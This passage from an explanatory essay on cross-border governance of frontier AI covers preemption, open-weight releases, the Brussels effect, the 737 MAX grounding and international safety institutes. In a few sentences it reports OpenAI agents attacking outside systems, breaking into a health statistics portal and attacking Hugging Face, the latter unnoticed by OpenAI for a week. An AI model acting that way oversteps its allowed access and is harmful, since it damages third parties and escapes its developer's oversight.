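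Khan, in her commentary on the proposal, warns that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, but a federal testing body might need years to develop its methods. In the meantime, developers would face neither an effective state law nor a working federal system. She also expects years of lawsuits over which state laws address "the same frontier safety risks". Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement was working.

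### Open-weight models cross every border

Italy's order against DeepSeek concerned a service that stored users' data in China. The order did not stop anyone from downloading R1, an open-weight model DeepSeek had released ten days earlier. Microsoft had also added R1 to its own cloud service on 29 January 2025, the day before the order. An Italian company could therefore use the model without sending any data to DeepSeek. This avoided much of the privacy problem, but the order would have given little protection if the model itself had been dangerous.

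China also lost control over what foreigners did with their own copies of R1. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, published a version it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. China's rules for chatbots still applied to services offered to the public in China.

A government that objects to an open-weight model can still act against companies that host it or build it into products. This affects many users, because the largest models need expensive hardware and many people use them through such companies. It doesn't stop a criminal group from running a private copy abroad, and developers can't do much about private copies either. In 2024, Meta's licence for some of its open Llama models gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. A company with lawyers would probably comply, but the licence could not stop anyone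 from copying the files.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants his proposed American standards body to test frontier models from every country, open or closed. TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how it would make Chinese developers submit their models. The United States could bar untested models from its market, but that would matter much less to a developer that gives its model away than to one that sells access there. Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that broad access makes AI more secure than barriers do. He may be right about some abilities, since defenders can also use an open model, but a country that disagrees with him has no way to opt out of an open release.

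### When the strictest rule governs, and when the laxest does

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad when companies find it easier to follow them everywhere. A developer that faces a strict rule in one market can follow it worldwide, make a separate version for that market, or leave.

Suppose a developer earns €2 billion from the market with the strictest rule. Following that rule worldwide would cost €500 million, while making a separate version for that market would cost €800 million, so the developer follows the rule worldwide. If a separate version cost only €100 million, the developer would make one, and customers elsewhere would get a product that doesn't follow the rule. If the developer earned only €50 million from the market, it would leave. The strictest rule therefore applies everywhere only if the market is valuable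 enough to stay in and a separate version would cost more than following the rule worldwide.

DeepSeek can easily limit an Italian warning to users in Italy. Alignment training would be harder to limit to one country because it changes the model itself, so a developer would have to train and test a second model to offer a less aligned one elsewhere. A European demand for better alignment should therefore spread further than a demand for better warnings. A demand for stricter filters might not spread at all, since a developer can switch filters on or off by location.

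For the same reason, export controls can affect people they don't target. In June 2026, Americans lost access to Fable and Mythos too, because Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreign nationals.

Developers can also delay a release in one market. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. A delay like this lets a cautious country learn from failures elsewhere, though those failures harm people in the countries that went first. It also postpones the benefits, and the developer may use it to persuade voters that the rules are too strict.

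A country's strict rule protects its people much less when the harm starts abroad. Even if Australia had banned every OpenAI product in 2026, an OpenAI agent in training could still have broken into its health statistics portal. Australians depend on the rules where the developer trains its models to protect them from that kind of harm. The least strict rule also governs open-weight releases, because a developer needs only one country that allows publication. If nine of ten countries forbid a release and the tenth permits it, people in all ten can download the model.

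### How countries grounded the 737 MAX

Aviation authorities share decisions about the same product. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet an agreed international minimum. For new designs, the United States and the EU have agreed that the authority on the manufacturer's side does most of the certification work, and the other side checks selected points before giving its own approval. This avoids much duplicated work, but it also spreads mistakes. Other authorities relied heavily on the FAA's work on the 737 MAX, so airlines around the world were flying an aircraft with the flawed MCAS software.

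After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, other authorities grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. China grounded it on 11 March and the EU on 12 March, when the FAA still maintained that it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data that suggested similarities between the two accidents.

China grounded the 737 MAX without needing to understand MCAS, because it judged that two crashes of new aircraft of the same type within five months were reason enough. It was in a trade war with the United States at the time, so safety may not have been its only motive, but the grounding also forced its own airlines to park nearly 100 aircraft. The authorities also disagreed about when the 737 MAX was safe to fly again. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, the EU followed in January 2021 after its own review, and China waited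 until December 2021.

An aviation authority can enforce its own safety standard because it controls its airspace and aircraft have to land. Governments have no comparable control over a website that people can reach by disguising their location, or over an agent running on a foreign server. They could still respond to an incident in another country without waiting for the home regulator to agree, as aviation authorities do. For closed models, this would require quick access to incident reports and a legal power to suspend the service locally.

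Mutual recognition would be harder to copy, since few governments certify frontier models and they have no agreed minimum standard. The rules would also have to settle which authority certifies each model. If approval from any one authority gave access to every market, a developer could apply to them all and the most lenient would in effect decide, as in the unilateralist's curse. Aviation avoids this by giving the manufacturer's home authority primary responsibility for certification. The same rule for frontier AI would leave most decisions to the United States and China.

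### Attempts at a common standard

In November 2024, government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Its members have tested models together and compared their methods, which could eventually make a result from one country meaningful in another. But joining gave members no power over releases. The network has since changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

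Australia may give the network a more practical role, though the parliamentary committee's recommendations are not yet law. According to Piper Alderman, the committee wants evaluators to have employee-like access to developers, and suggests that a company training its models abroad could meet this requirement through the network. Australia would then accept another country's assessment, much as aviation authorities do, and developers wouldn't have to admit a separate team for every government. This would protect Australians only if the foreign institute could get the necessary access, and even Britain's institute can't compel developers to provide it.

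After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with another exchange planned by November, Axios reported. Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If an American agent attacked a Chinese system, officials could use the incident channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But they can pass on only what they know, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. A channel for warnings also doesn't commit either country to stop a release.

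Britain hopes to reach an international agreement in 2027 at the G20, a sensible place to try because the United States and China both belong to it. But such an agreement might require little. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain, the United States and the EU signed in 2024, exempts national security and lets each country choose how to address the risks from private companies. A new agreement with the same gaps would hardly affect the release of frontier models.

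Countries don't need identical rules for every closed model, since each can refuse a service or demand changes before it goes on sale. They most need a common rule for open-weight releases and for agents that can cause harm across borders. Such a rule would work only if every country with a capable developer joined. In both cases, countries without a frontier developer also bear risks they can't refuse. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan gives no African government a voice in the body that would vet the models. The G20 would give a say to South Africa and the African Union, both members, but most of the world's governments would have no seat of their own.
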